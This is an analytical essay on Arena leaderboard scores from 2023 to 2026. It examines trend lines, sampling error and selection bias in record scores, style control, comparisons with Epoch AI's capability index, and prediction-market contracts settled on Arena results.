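| Leaderboard date | Leader | Score | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 1169 | Elo |
| 29 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 1255 | Bradley-Terry |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | 1443 | Bradley-Terry |
| 12 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 1478 (+6/−7) | Bradley-Terry |
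| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1506 | Bradley-Terry with style control |
| 22 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1517 (±7) | Bradley-Terry with style control |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 (±9) | Bradley-Terry with style control |

The October figures come from LLM Reference, a website that copies scores from Arena's dataset. Argon had 10,083 votes by then and Carbon 4,403.

The scoring changed twice, so it is safer to calculate rates of progress within one method. Just before Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived, xAI's Grok 3 led with about 1404 points. That was 149 more than Claude 3 Opus had a year earlier, a rise of about 12.6 points a month.

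A single leaderboard covers most of 2026. In September, Arena listed Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 1505 and Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 1506, so new models had raised the top score by one point in four months. By late October, Fable 5 was at 1503 and Gemini 4 Carbon was at 1527. The top score rose by about 25 points from February to October, or three a month, less than a quarter of the earlier rate.

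Launch-week scores give a similar result. Google announced a score of 1501 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and a year later Carbon led with 1527.

### Testing a published trend line

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, fitted a straight line to the Arena scores of leading models by release date:

score = 159.42 × release date − 321,514.88

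The release date is in decimal years, so 1 July 2025 is 2025.5. The slope of 159 points a year is close to the roughly 150 points the leaders gained in the year to March 2025. The table compares the line with the scores of seven prominent models. The last four scores include style control, which was not yet the default when the paper came out.

| Model | Released | Line | Arena score | Difference |
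|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1178 | 1255 | +77 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 1331 | 1404 | +73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | March 2025 | 1347 | 1443 | +96 |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 1406 | 1442 | +36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1485 | 1505 | +20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 1539 | 1503 | −36 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 1601 | 1527 | −74 |

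The line is 77 points too low for Claude 3 Opus and also too low for the models of mid-2025, so the later gap may not mean that progress had sped up. The line seems to have the right slope for the leaders of that period but to be too low throughout, perhaps because the fit included weaker models.

The line rose above the top score around March 2026, and by October it was 74 points too high. The switch to style control may explain some of this change, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only 26 points at the switch, while the difference between the line and the top score shifted by 170 points between March 2025 and October 2026.

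### Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena under the code name "nebula" and released it on 25 March 2025. Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), said the model had debuted in first place "by a significant margin". The Pulse's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp's performance in math and science* reported that it had 1443 points, 39 more than Grok 3.

With only 3,000 votes, Grok 3's score would have a 95% interval of about ±12 points. Even then, its 39-point lead would be more than four standard errors, so chance can't have produced most of it. Under the assumptions used earlier, choosing the luckiest of ten private variants would have added only about four points of error.

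Sharma (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump*, called the model's rise the largest jump ever seen on the leaderboard. Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI* ranked it second, behind GPT-4 Turbo's jump past Claude 1 in 2023, and noted that a new leader is normally barely ahead. GPT-4 had already been ahead of Claude 1 in July 2023, so the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo probably works only if one leaves out the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which LMSYS had taken off the site for a while.

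The jumps were also measured from different baselines. Sharma's 40 points are the lead over the nearest rivals, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. The Pulse also reported a 63-point gain over Google's previous model, Gemini 2.0, which had 1380 points, but most of that gain only brought Google level with its competitors.

The lead quickly shrank by eight points, to 31. When DeepLearning.AI published *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, the model had 1437 points, and a version of GPT-4o dated 26 March was second with 1406. Gemini's score had fallen by six points, and the second-place score was two points higher than before.

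### The June update

The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google announced on 5 June had 1470 points and led the May version by 24. In Cherry Studio's copy of the leaderboard from 12 June, the gap was 32 points, with a 95% interval of about ±9. By 25 June the leader had 12,327 votes and the gap was 31 points.

This table converts the rises into months of the earlier trend, at 12.6 points a month:

| Rise | Points | Months of earlier trend |
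|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lead over Grok 3 at launch | 39 | 3.1 |
| March 2025 version, lead over GPT-4o soon after launch | 31 | 2.5 |
| March 2025, gain over Gemini 2.0 | 63 | 5.0 |
| June 2025 update, as announced | 24 | 1.9 |
| June 2025 update, on 12 June | 32 | 2.5 |

How long a rise took matters as well as its size. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 26 days after GPT-4.5, and the top score rose by 39 points, when the earlier trend would have added about 11. Between the March and June announcements, it rose 27 points in 72 days, from 1443 to 1470. The trend would have added 30, so the June rise was close to the earlier rate. The next section covers the statistical question of whether the March rise is unusual enough to count as a jump.

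Google also said it had improved the model's style and formatting in response to feedback. These scores had no style control, so some of the 24 points may have come from better presentation. But the June model also came first in Cherry Studio's separate style-controlled ranking.

A rise as large as the one in March 2025 can attract little notice if two companies' models each account for part of it. Gemini 3 Pro's announced score of 1501 in November 2025 was about 49 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But two of xAI's Grok 4.1 models had joined Arena the day before. One of them scored 1465 on the 1 December leaderboard, so Gemini 3 Pro led the next model by at most 36 points. If xAI had released its models a week later, Google could have announced a larger lead than in March.

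### How long leaders stay on top

Arena analysed how long each leader since mid-2023 stayed in first place. According to Smith, who reported the results, a top model now keeps the lead for about 35 days on average. Most leave the top five within five months and the top ten after about seven months. OpenAI's o1, once a leader, had fallen to 56th place, and Claude 3 Opus had fallen to 139th.

GPT-4 stayed at the top much longer. When Claude 3 passed it on Arena in March 2024, Willison (2024) pointed out that GPT-4 was more than a year old and that everyone else had needed that long to catch up.

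The 35-day average does not fit 2026 well. Claude Opus 4.6 joined the Text leaderboard in early February, and Arena's *March 2026* (2026) reported that it was still on top. It was also first on 8 April, according to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026). Claude Fable 5 joined on 10 June and was first in July and September. Unless another model briefly overtook them, Opus 4.6 led for about four months and Fable 5 for more than three.

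The leader can change often even when the top score rises slowly. If the top score rises by 150 points a year and the leader changes every 35 days, each new leader adds about 14 points. At the 2026 rate, each would add about three points, which is less than the sampling error of most leaders' scores. A few hundred votes could then decide which model is first. A long stay in first place can be just as accidental, as Fable 5 was only one point ahead of the model it had replaced.

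On the Epoch index, which doesn't use votes, models also now hold first place for less time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that GPT-4 led for about a year and that o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

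### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The research group Epoch AI fixes its index at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, so new models don't shift the scale. It drew one line through the non-reasoning models that outscored all earlier non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another through the reasoning models that set records from September 2024. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second 14.

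The date of the change depends on the method. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI placed it in April 2024 and estimated that the rate had increased by 90%. The same analysis found that the rate for the time horizon measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, increased by 40% in October 2024. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

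Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves to check that such a change was not just a product of the chosen curve. Each curve was fitted to early data and used to predict the results of later models, mainly those from the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best for the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. A single straight line did best for a fourth measure, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a sudden change.

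Arena's scores may have started rising faster at about the same time. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 in December 2023. Claude 3 Opus, released a year after that version, scored 1255, a gain of 54 points. Grok 3, released about a year after Claude 3 Opus, scored 1404, a gain of 149. These scores come from different leaderboards, but even if the first gain is 20 points too small, the second is twice as large. Companies were also learning more about Arena's visitors in this period, so the faster rise on Arena may have a different cause from the one on Epoch's index.

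Individual rises differ in size between Arena and Epoch's index. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the best-known rise on Arena. It also led Epoch's index when it came out, but its score of 144.6 was only two points above that of o1, released in December 2024. The index's trend would have added four points in the roughly three months between the two releases. OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro on the index 22 days after Gemini's release, but Gemini was still first on Arena in July.

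### Why did the two measures part in 2026?

Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 153 on Epoch's index in November 2025. By late 2026 the best score was 173, according to the comparison table in Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)*. The index's top score thus rose 20 points in about a year, well above the trend of 14, while Arena's top score rose by about 26.

One possible reason is that the two series follow different models. Seven models set records on the index between October 2025 and June 2026, but Arena's changelog shows only Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5 joining the Text leaderboard. Four of the others were OpenAI's expensive "Pro" versions and the fifth was a coding model. This explains little of the difference, however, because models that appear in both rankings show it too:

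| Model | Released | Epoch index | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 1505 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 1503 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 1485 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | 1490 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 1491 |

The Arena scores are from 22 October, except for Opus 4.6's score, which is from September. Some models may have used different reasoning settings in the two rankings.

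From Claude 3 Opus to Grok 3, each one-point rise on Epoch's index came with a rise of about 12 Arena points. At that ratio, Fable 5 would have been about 90 Arena points ahead of Opus 4.6, but the two were level. Opus 5 scored almost seven points higher than Opus 4.6 on the index, equal to about half a year of progress, but Arena visitors liked it slightly less. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was level with Opus 5 on Arena despite being seven points behind on the index.

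Several explanations fit these figures:

- Visitors may not notice the improvements, or may meet them on too few prompts to change many votes.
- Companies may have improved other things. Epoch AI warns that the gains it measured are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training is easier. Advice or creative writing may have improved less.
- Earlier scores may have included gains that companies could make only once, such as the gain from starting to test many private variants.
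- The prompts may have changed. The votes from ordinary chats that Arena began to count in May 2026 came with longer and harder prompts, which could favour some models over others.

Scoring changes are a less likely cause. Style control was the default throughout this period, and a new anchor can't affect the comparison between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 on the same leaderboard. The votes from ordinary chats should, if anything, have widened the gaps between models.

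Direct battles between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, sorted by topic and difficulty, would help distinguish between the explanations. If Opus 5 won clearly on expert programming prompts and lost on everyday ones, the first two explanations would become more likely. If it also lost on prompts where an expert could verify that its answers were better, the problem would be what visitors reward.

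## Can the history show how often AI progress jumps?

Arena's history puts only loose limits on how often AI progress jumps. First place has changed about 37 times in about 3.6 years, or once every 35 days on average. Lucky votes, formatting and new rules all affect the size of the rise at each change, and even perfectly smooth progress would produce some large rises. The best-known large rise, in March 2025, was too large to be chance, but it's less clear that it was a jump in capability.

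### What one step contains

Call the difference between a new leader's score and the previous leader's score a step. It is the sum of five parts:

step = real change in preference + style change + selection bias + rule or population change + sampling error

Each part is a difference between the two leaders. If both companies picked the best of ten similar private variants, for example, most of the selection bias cancels out. Public data say something about every part:

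| Part of the step | What public data can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Its typical size, from intervals or vote counts | Its value in any one step |
| Style change | The step with and without style control on the same day | Whether the longer answers also had better content |
| Selection bias | How far scores fall once fresh votes arrive | How many private variants each company tested |
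| Rule or population change | How old models' scores moved when Arena changed a rule | The effect on each model, unless Arena publishes the votes |
| Real change in preference | What is left after subtracting the other parts | Whether it reflects capability |

The real change is estimated as what remains after the other effects are subtracted, so its error combines the errors of all the other estimates. Suppose the sampling error has a standard deviation of 9 points, and the estimates for style, selection and rules have standard errors of 5, 3 and 5 points. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the remainder is about 12 points. Its 95% interval is therefore ±23 points, and most steps are smaller than 23 points.

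The size of a step also depends on when someone reads the leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Argon entered Arena with 1525 points and Gemini 4 Carbon with 1528, a step of three points (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). But Argon had slipped to 1517 by late October, so Carbon was about 11 points ahead when it arrived. The lead was four points in mid-November and seven a week later, according to two consecutive editions of *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a weekly Chinese summary of Arena's tables. The standard error was about six points in October, so the gap could easily have been any of these sizes.

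### How much of the variation could be error?

The published trend line rises 159 points a year, so if a new leader appeared every 35 days, each would add about 15 points on average. Suppose the steps also had a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a variance of 225. The next table shows how much of that variance sampling error could account for. The first three rows use the standard-error formula, and the last two use Arena's published intervals.

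| Models compared | Standard error of the gap | Variance | Share of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 votes each | 15.5 | 241 | 107% |
| 3,000 votes each | 9.0 | 80 | 36% |
| 10,000 votes each | 4.9 | 24 | 11% |
| Argon (±7) and Carbon (±9), October 2026 | 5.8 | 34 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 (±5) and Claude Opus 4.6 (±4), September 2026 | 3.3 | 11 | 5% |

With 1,000 votes for each model, error alone could produce all of the variation. The last row comes from IT之家's September table, where the two models had 27,189 and 72,099 votes. Models that have just taken first place rarely have that many votes, so the upper rows are closer to a typical launch.

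The shares also depend on the assumption that progress is fairly fast. At the 2026 rate of three points a month, each new leader would add only 3.5 points if one appeared every 35 days. With 3,000 votes per model, the error in measuring that gain would be more than twice its size.

The latest three steps in the top score also vary no more than they would from error alone with 3,000 votes per model, though three steps are very few. Fable 5 led with 1507 points in early September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took over with 1509 later that month, and Argon and Carbon followed with 1525 and 1528. These launch scores give steps of 2, 16 and 3 points, with a standard deviation of about 8.

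Something other than chance must explain most of a 40-point rise. If each model has 3,000 votes, a 40-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large between two equally strong models about four times in a million. Even over 37 changes of leader, the probability of seeing at least one such gap by chance is below 1 in 5,000.

Chance could still have made an ordinary step look like a jump. Gemini 2.5 Pro took a 39-point lead in March 2025. The earlier trend would have added about 11 points since the last major release, so error would have had to supply only the other 28, or 3.1 standard errors. An error that large would occur at least once in 37 steps about 3% of the time. This is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out chance as a large contributor.

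### Why new records overstate progress

A model becomes a new leader only if its measured score is higher than the old leader's. Lucky models pass this test more often than unlucky ones, so the average new leader has been lucky, even if its company tested only one variant.

A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the real differences between strong new models and the current leader follow a normal distribution, with the new models 10 points weaker on average and a standard deviation of 15. Each new model has as many votes as the leader, and the errors in their scores are independent and average zero. The table covers only the new models that take first place.

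| Votes per model | Newcomers that take first place | Average measured lead | Real part | Error part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 14.0 points | 1.6 | 12.4 |
| 3,000 | 28% | 10.9 points | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 26% | 9.6 points | 7.7 | 1.9 |

With 3,000 votes, half of the average new leader's lead is luck. This simplified calculation ignores that the old leader has usually been lucky too, which makes it harder to beat.

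These errors don't accumulate from one leader to the next. If luck raised a leader's score, the score falls as new votes arrive, and the next model has a lower score to beat. From Opus 5.5's launch to Carbon's, the top score rose 19 points, from 1509 to 1528. Argon first scored 16 points above Opus 5.5's launch score, then lost eight, and Carbon scored 11 points above Argon's reduced score. Adding only the rises gives 27 points. The total rise over a long period is therefore more reliable than the sum of the individual steps.

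Research on weather records supports this. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (2012) simulated random values around a slowly rising average, in a million runs of 1,000 values each. According to the study, once the average has risen far enough relative to the random variation, the typical record should rise at nearly the same rate as the average, plus an extra amount that grows more and more slowly. A long series of top scores can therefore give about the right rate of progress while always staying above the typical strong model's score.

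### Large steps without any jumps

Even without luck in the votes, smooth progress can produce very uneven steps. Suppose the best available model improves by exactly 159 points a year and Arena measures every score perfectly. New leaders arrive at random moments, on average every 35 days, and each is exactly as good as the trend line at its release. The size of a step then depends only on the wait since the previous one:

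probability of a step of at least *x* points = e^(−*x*/15.2)

About 7% of steps would be 40 points or more, so in 37 steps we should expect two or three that large, with a 94% chance of at least one. The largest step would typically be about 60 points and come after a wait of nearly five months.

This long upper tail comes entirely from the release dates. The standard deviation of the steps is also 15 points, so irregular releases could produce all the variation assumed in the earlier table. A histogram of step sizes can't show whether AI progress jumps unless it also accounts for the time between steps.

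The next table compares the expected number of large steps in 37 changes of leader with the number that rise far above the trend. The second column uses the smooth model with perfect scores. The third subtracts the trend over each wait, so only sampling error remains, with 3,000 votes for each model.

| Threshold | Steps at least this large | Steps at least this far above the trend |
|---|---|---|
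| 10 points | 19 | 5 |
| 20 points | 10 | 0.5 |
| 30 points | 5 | 0.02 |
| 40 points | 2.7 | below 0.001 |

Subtracting the trend removes nearly all the false jumps above 20 points, but real models don't fall exactly on a trend line. If the real quality of new leaders varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 15 points, the March 2025 rise, which was 28 points above the trend, is only 1.6 standard deviations once sampling error is included. It would then be within the normal variation between releases.

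Epoch AI faced a related problem when it tested whether AI progress had accelerated, because frequent releases can make progress look faster in a list of record-setting models. In one version of its data, it therefore drew straight lines between the records to get a value for every day. In another, it used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The main conclusions held in all four versions it tried. Arena's published history would allow the same checks.

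### How the threshold changes the count

Statisticians have studied records that count only if they beat the previous record by a minimum margin, δ. *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model* (2020) analyses these δ-records for random values around a steady trend, which is close to the situation on Arena.

Without a margin or a trend, the expected number of records among independent values is the same for any continuous distribution. A hundred values contain 5.2 records on average. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) explains that this rule fails once a margin is required, because the count then depends on how common extremely high values are. Nobody knows how often a company produces an exceptional AI model, and two equally reasonable assumptions about this can lead to very different expected numbers of jumps.

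Even the count of past jumps changes with the margin. These are the most prominent rises since the start of 2025:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead in March 2025, which was 39 or 40 points depending on the source
- its June 2025 update, which gained 24 points in Google's announcement and 32 on the leaderboard a week later
- Gemini 3 Pro's lead in November 2025, which was at most 36 points
- Argon's lead over Opus 5.5 at its launch, which was 16 points

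A threshold of 40 points gives one jump or none, depending on whether one uses Sharma's figure or the slightly lower one. A threshold of 30 gives one to three. A threshold of 15 could give four, and a complete list would probably include more.

The number of jumps also depends on which earlier score a new one is compared with. *Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error* (2013) notes that this can be either the last maximum or the last record that counted. In 2025, the top score rose from 1404 to 1443 and then, in June, to 1470. Neither rise counts as a jump if a new score must exceed the last maximum by 50 points. But if it must exceed the last counted record by 50, and that record was 1404, the June score counts because it was 66 points higher.

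If a jump is defined by comparing a rise with the earlier rate of progress, the result also depends on the period chosen. Argon added 16 points to the top score four days after Opus 5.5 had taken the lead, when the published trend would have added less than two. Over those four days, its arrival looks like a small jump. But the top score had risen by only about 20 points in the eight months since Opus 4.6 joined in February, while the trend would have added about 100, so over that longer period the same event is part of a slowdown.

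The fairest way to define a jump is to set its threshold, starting point and period before looking at the scores. Otherwise, analysts can easily choose a definition that fits the rise everyone already remembers.

### What 3.6 years can rule out

Suppose jumps happen at random at a constant rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in 3.6 years is

e^(−3.6λ)

This falls to 5% when λ is 0.83. Even if Arena's history contained no jumps at all, a true rate of up to about 0.8 a year would therefore remain compatible with it at the usual 95% level. The limits are higher if the history contains jumps:

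| Jumps counted in 3.6 years | Observed rate per year | 95% upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The lower limits on the rate of jumps are just as loose. If March 2025 was the only jump, a two-sided 95% interval for the rate runs from about one in 140 years to three in two years. Arena would have to go 15 years without a jump to bring the upper bound below one every five years.

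These bounds assume that every real jump would be visible. If only half of them show up in the votes, the upper bound after a jump-free history doubles to about 1.7 jumps a year. If we trust only the period since style control became the default, we have about a year and a half of data, which gives a bound of roughly two a year.

The rate of jumps may also change over time. If jumps come from new training methods, several could arrive close together and then stop. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off rise and a faster trend on three of its four measures. A short series of top-ranked models has too few points to reliably separate a one-off rise from a faster trend, and even a clear estimate of the rate in 2024 would not give the rate for 2027.

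### Telling a jump from an error

When a new leader's launch score is lucky, the luck enlarges the step to that score and tends to shrink the next one, so successive steps between launch scores should be negatively correlated. If the steps have a variance of 225 and each score rests on 3,000 votes, the expected correlation is −40/225, or about −0.18. If the steps were entirely error, it would be −0.5. (Both figures ignore the rule that a new leader must beat the old one.) With 37 steps, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.17. The test could therefore show that error doesn't explain all the variation in the steps, but it could easily miss a moderate amount of error.

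Fresh votes are more useful for checking an individual rise. If a model's true lead is 40 points, about 580 new votes for each model are enough for the 95% interval to exclude zero. This check should exclude votes from private testing, because the company may have chosen the variant based on them. Arena has labelled scores that include those votes preliminary since September 2025, but it doesn't publish a separate score from the new votes.

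The March 2025 rise held up well at first. Gemini 2.5 Pro led xAI's Grok 3 by 39 points at launch and by 35 soon afterwards, when *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* listed them at 1437 and 1402. Its lead over second place had shrunk to 31 only because a new version of GPT-4o had entered above Grok 3. Argon's lead also lasted, going from 16 points at launch to 15 in mid-November, when IT之家 listed Argon at 1522 and Opus 5.5 at 1507. Even if both models' intervals were as wide as Argon's was in October (±7), a 15-point gap would be about three standard errors.

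### Battles against frozen models

A lasting lead can still come from a change in prompts or voters. One check is to compare how the new and old leaders do against the same frozen models in the same weeks. If the new leader does better in those battles, a shift in the zero point or in the mix of opponents can't explain its higher score.

Chen and colleagues used a method that would strengthen such a check. They measured sudden shifts in the share of "both are bad" votes at 11 major changes to Arena's battle page and at 36 dates without a major change. The average shift was 1.6 percentage points for both groups. Applying the same comparison to scores would show how much those of frozen models move in an ordinary week, and a supposed jump would have to be clearly larger.

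This test needs data on individual battles, which Arena has published for only part of its history. The large log that Chen and colleagues used ends on 14 August 2024. LMArena (2025) released another set of about 140,000 conversations, covering 17 April to 25 July 2025. The March 2025 rise falls between the two, so outsiders can't reconstruct it battle by battle.

The June update can be examined, but the site officially launched its new interface on 27 May, nine days before Google announced the June version. If visitors to the new site had different tastes, that could explain some of the rise. Comparing the May and June versions only in battles from the new interface would largely remove this problem, provided both versions were still on the site.

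Google also reported a 35-point gain for the June version on WebDev Arena, where visitors compare web pages that models have built. This is evidence of a real improvement because the votes and tasks are different. But WebDev Arena also measures preference, and an attractive layout may help there too.

### Does the March 2025 rise survive style control?

Sharma reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in every category in March 2025, including mathematics and creative writing. Its lead therefore didn't depend on one type of prompt, but voters' preference for its formatting could have helped it in every category.

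Later scores give reason to doubt Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of about 40 points over GPT-4.5 in March. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1451 with 54,137 votes and GPT-4.5 at 1441 with 14,644, a lead of only ten points. The GPT-4.5 entry was a snapshot from a fixed date, so it should not have improved since March. The Gemini entry was probably the June version, which visitors had preferred to its predecessor, so if anything the lead should have grown.

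Most obviously, the October scores had style control by default and the March scores did not. Arena had also changed its filters and weights, and the two models had received many of their votes at different times, so the 30-point difference can't all be attributed to style. But the comparison suggests that a large part of the best-known jump on Arena depended on how the scores were calculated.

Arena's published history should allow a better test, which is to compare the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 on the same day in late March 2025, with and without style control. If Gemini's lead stayed near 40 points with style control, formatting was not the cause. If it shrank to 15, style control would have removed most of the unusual part of the rise, because the trend alone would have added about 11 points.

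### Do other measures show the same jump?

Epoch AI's index doesn't show a jump in March 2025, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead there was smaller than the trend would have produced. A small jump might not show up, though, because the index isn't very precise either. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 146.2, with an uncertainty range from 143.4 to 152.0. At 14 points a year, that range covers more than seven months of progress.

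Epoch AI's index can also rise while Arena's top score stays the same. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the index, about five points above the old one, or roughly four months of progress at the trend rate. IT之家 reported that it entered Arena in seventh place with 1503 points, level with Opus 4.6 from February, so it left Arena's top score unchanged even if the record reflected a jump in capability.

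Arena scores can jump when a company has mainly improved the presentation of its answers, and a jump in capability may not show up in them if the gains are in work that few visitors ask for. The number of jumps on Arena is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of jumps in capability.

A leaderboard rise would still be good evidence of a jump in AI progress if it lasted with fresh votes, appeared against frozen models, stayed the same under style control and came with a similar rise on tests without voters. An error in the leaderboard would be a poor explanation for such a rise. None of the rises described here has clearly met all four conditions.

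### What contracts on Arena scores predict

People can also bet on Arena scores. The contracts usually pay $1 if a stated event happens on the leaderboard, so a price of 26 cents implies a probability of about 26%. The prices therefore forecast leaderboard results, as defined by each contract's exact rules, rather than AI progress itself.

*AISPIKE* sets the terms of a contract on Kalshi, an American exchange. The contract pays if a model reaches a given Arena score before a certain date. Kalshi checks the leaderboard every day at 10 a.m. New York time and ignores revisions made after the contract expires. One high enough reading triggers payment, even if the score falls the next week.

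A lucky measurement can therefore make the contract pay. Suppose a model's true score is 1540 and the contract requires 1550. With 3,000 votes, the model has about a 6% chance of a measured score that high. If four models with the same true score launch before the deadline, the chance that at least one reaches 1550 is about 21%. If Arena moved the zero point up by ten points, the contract would pay without any new model.

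Some prediction markets are described as measuring AI capability but pay out on Arena scores. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) describes a contract on the "difference in capability" between the best OpenAI and Google models, but the payout depends on the difference between their Arena scores. Robinhood's *AI capability growth this year?* offered contracts on whether the top score would reach 1500, 1550 or 1600 before 2026, with style control removed. All three contracts later stood at one cent, which suggests that even the lowest threshold was missed. Yet Google had announced a score of 1501 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Both results can be right if Google's score included style control, as the default view did by then.

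The rules for ties can also decide who wins. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, a tie in rank goes to the model with the higher score, then to the one with more votes, and then to the one released earlier. Kalshi's *TOPAI* pays if a company has the sole top-ranked model on any single day, so a tie doesn't count. The same leaderboard could produce a winner under one contract and none under the other. A contract on the best company at the end of 2025 would have settled a tied score by alphabetical order. According to Struct, that contract had 12,396 traders and about $6 million in trades.

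According to Struct, another contract depends on the next xAI model's score at noon on the day after its release, or the first score available after that. A model that took part in private testing has had little time to collect fresh votes by then, so this is when its score is most likely to be too high.

Prices can still show what traders expected before a release, which is useful because a jump should come as a surprise. In June 2026, prices on Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* implied a 26.5% chance of a model reaching 1550 by the end of the year, 13% for 1600 and 8.5% for 1700. They also implied that if a model reached 1600, there was a 65% chance that it or another model would reach 1700 in the same period. Traders who believed this would have to expect very large jumps or a change to the scale. A simpler explanation is that few people were trading,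 as only $38 had changed hands in the previous 24 hours. The prices are therefore weak evidence of how likely a jump was.
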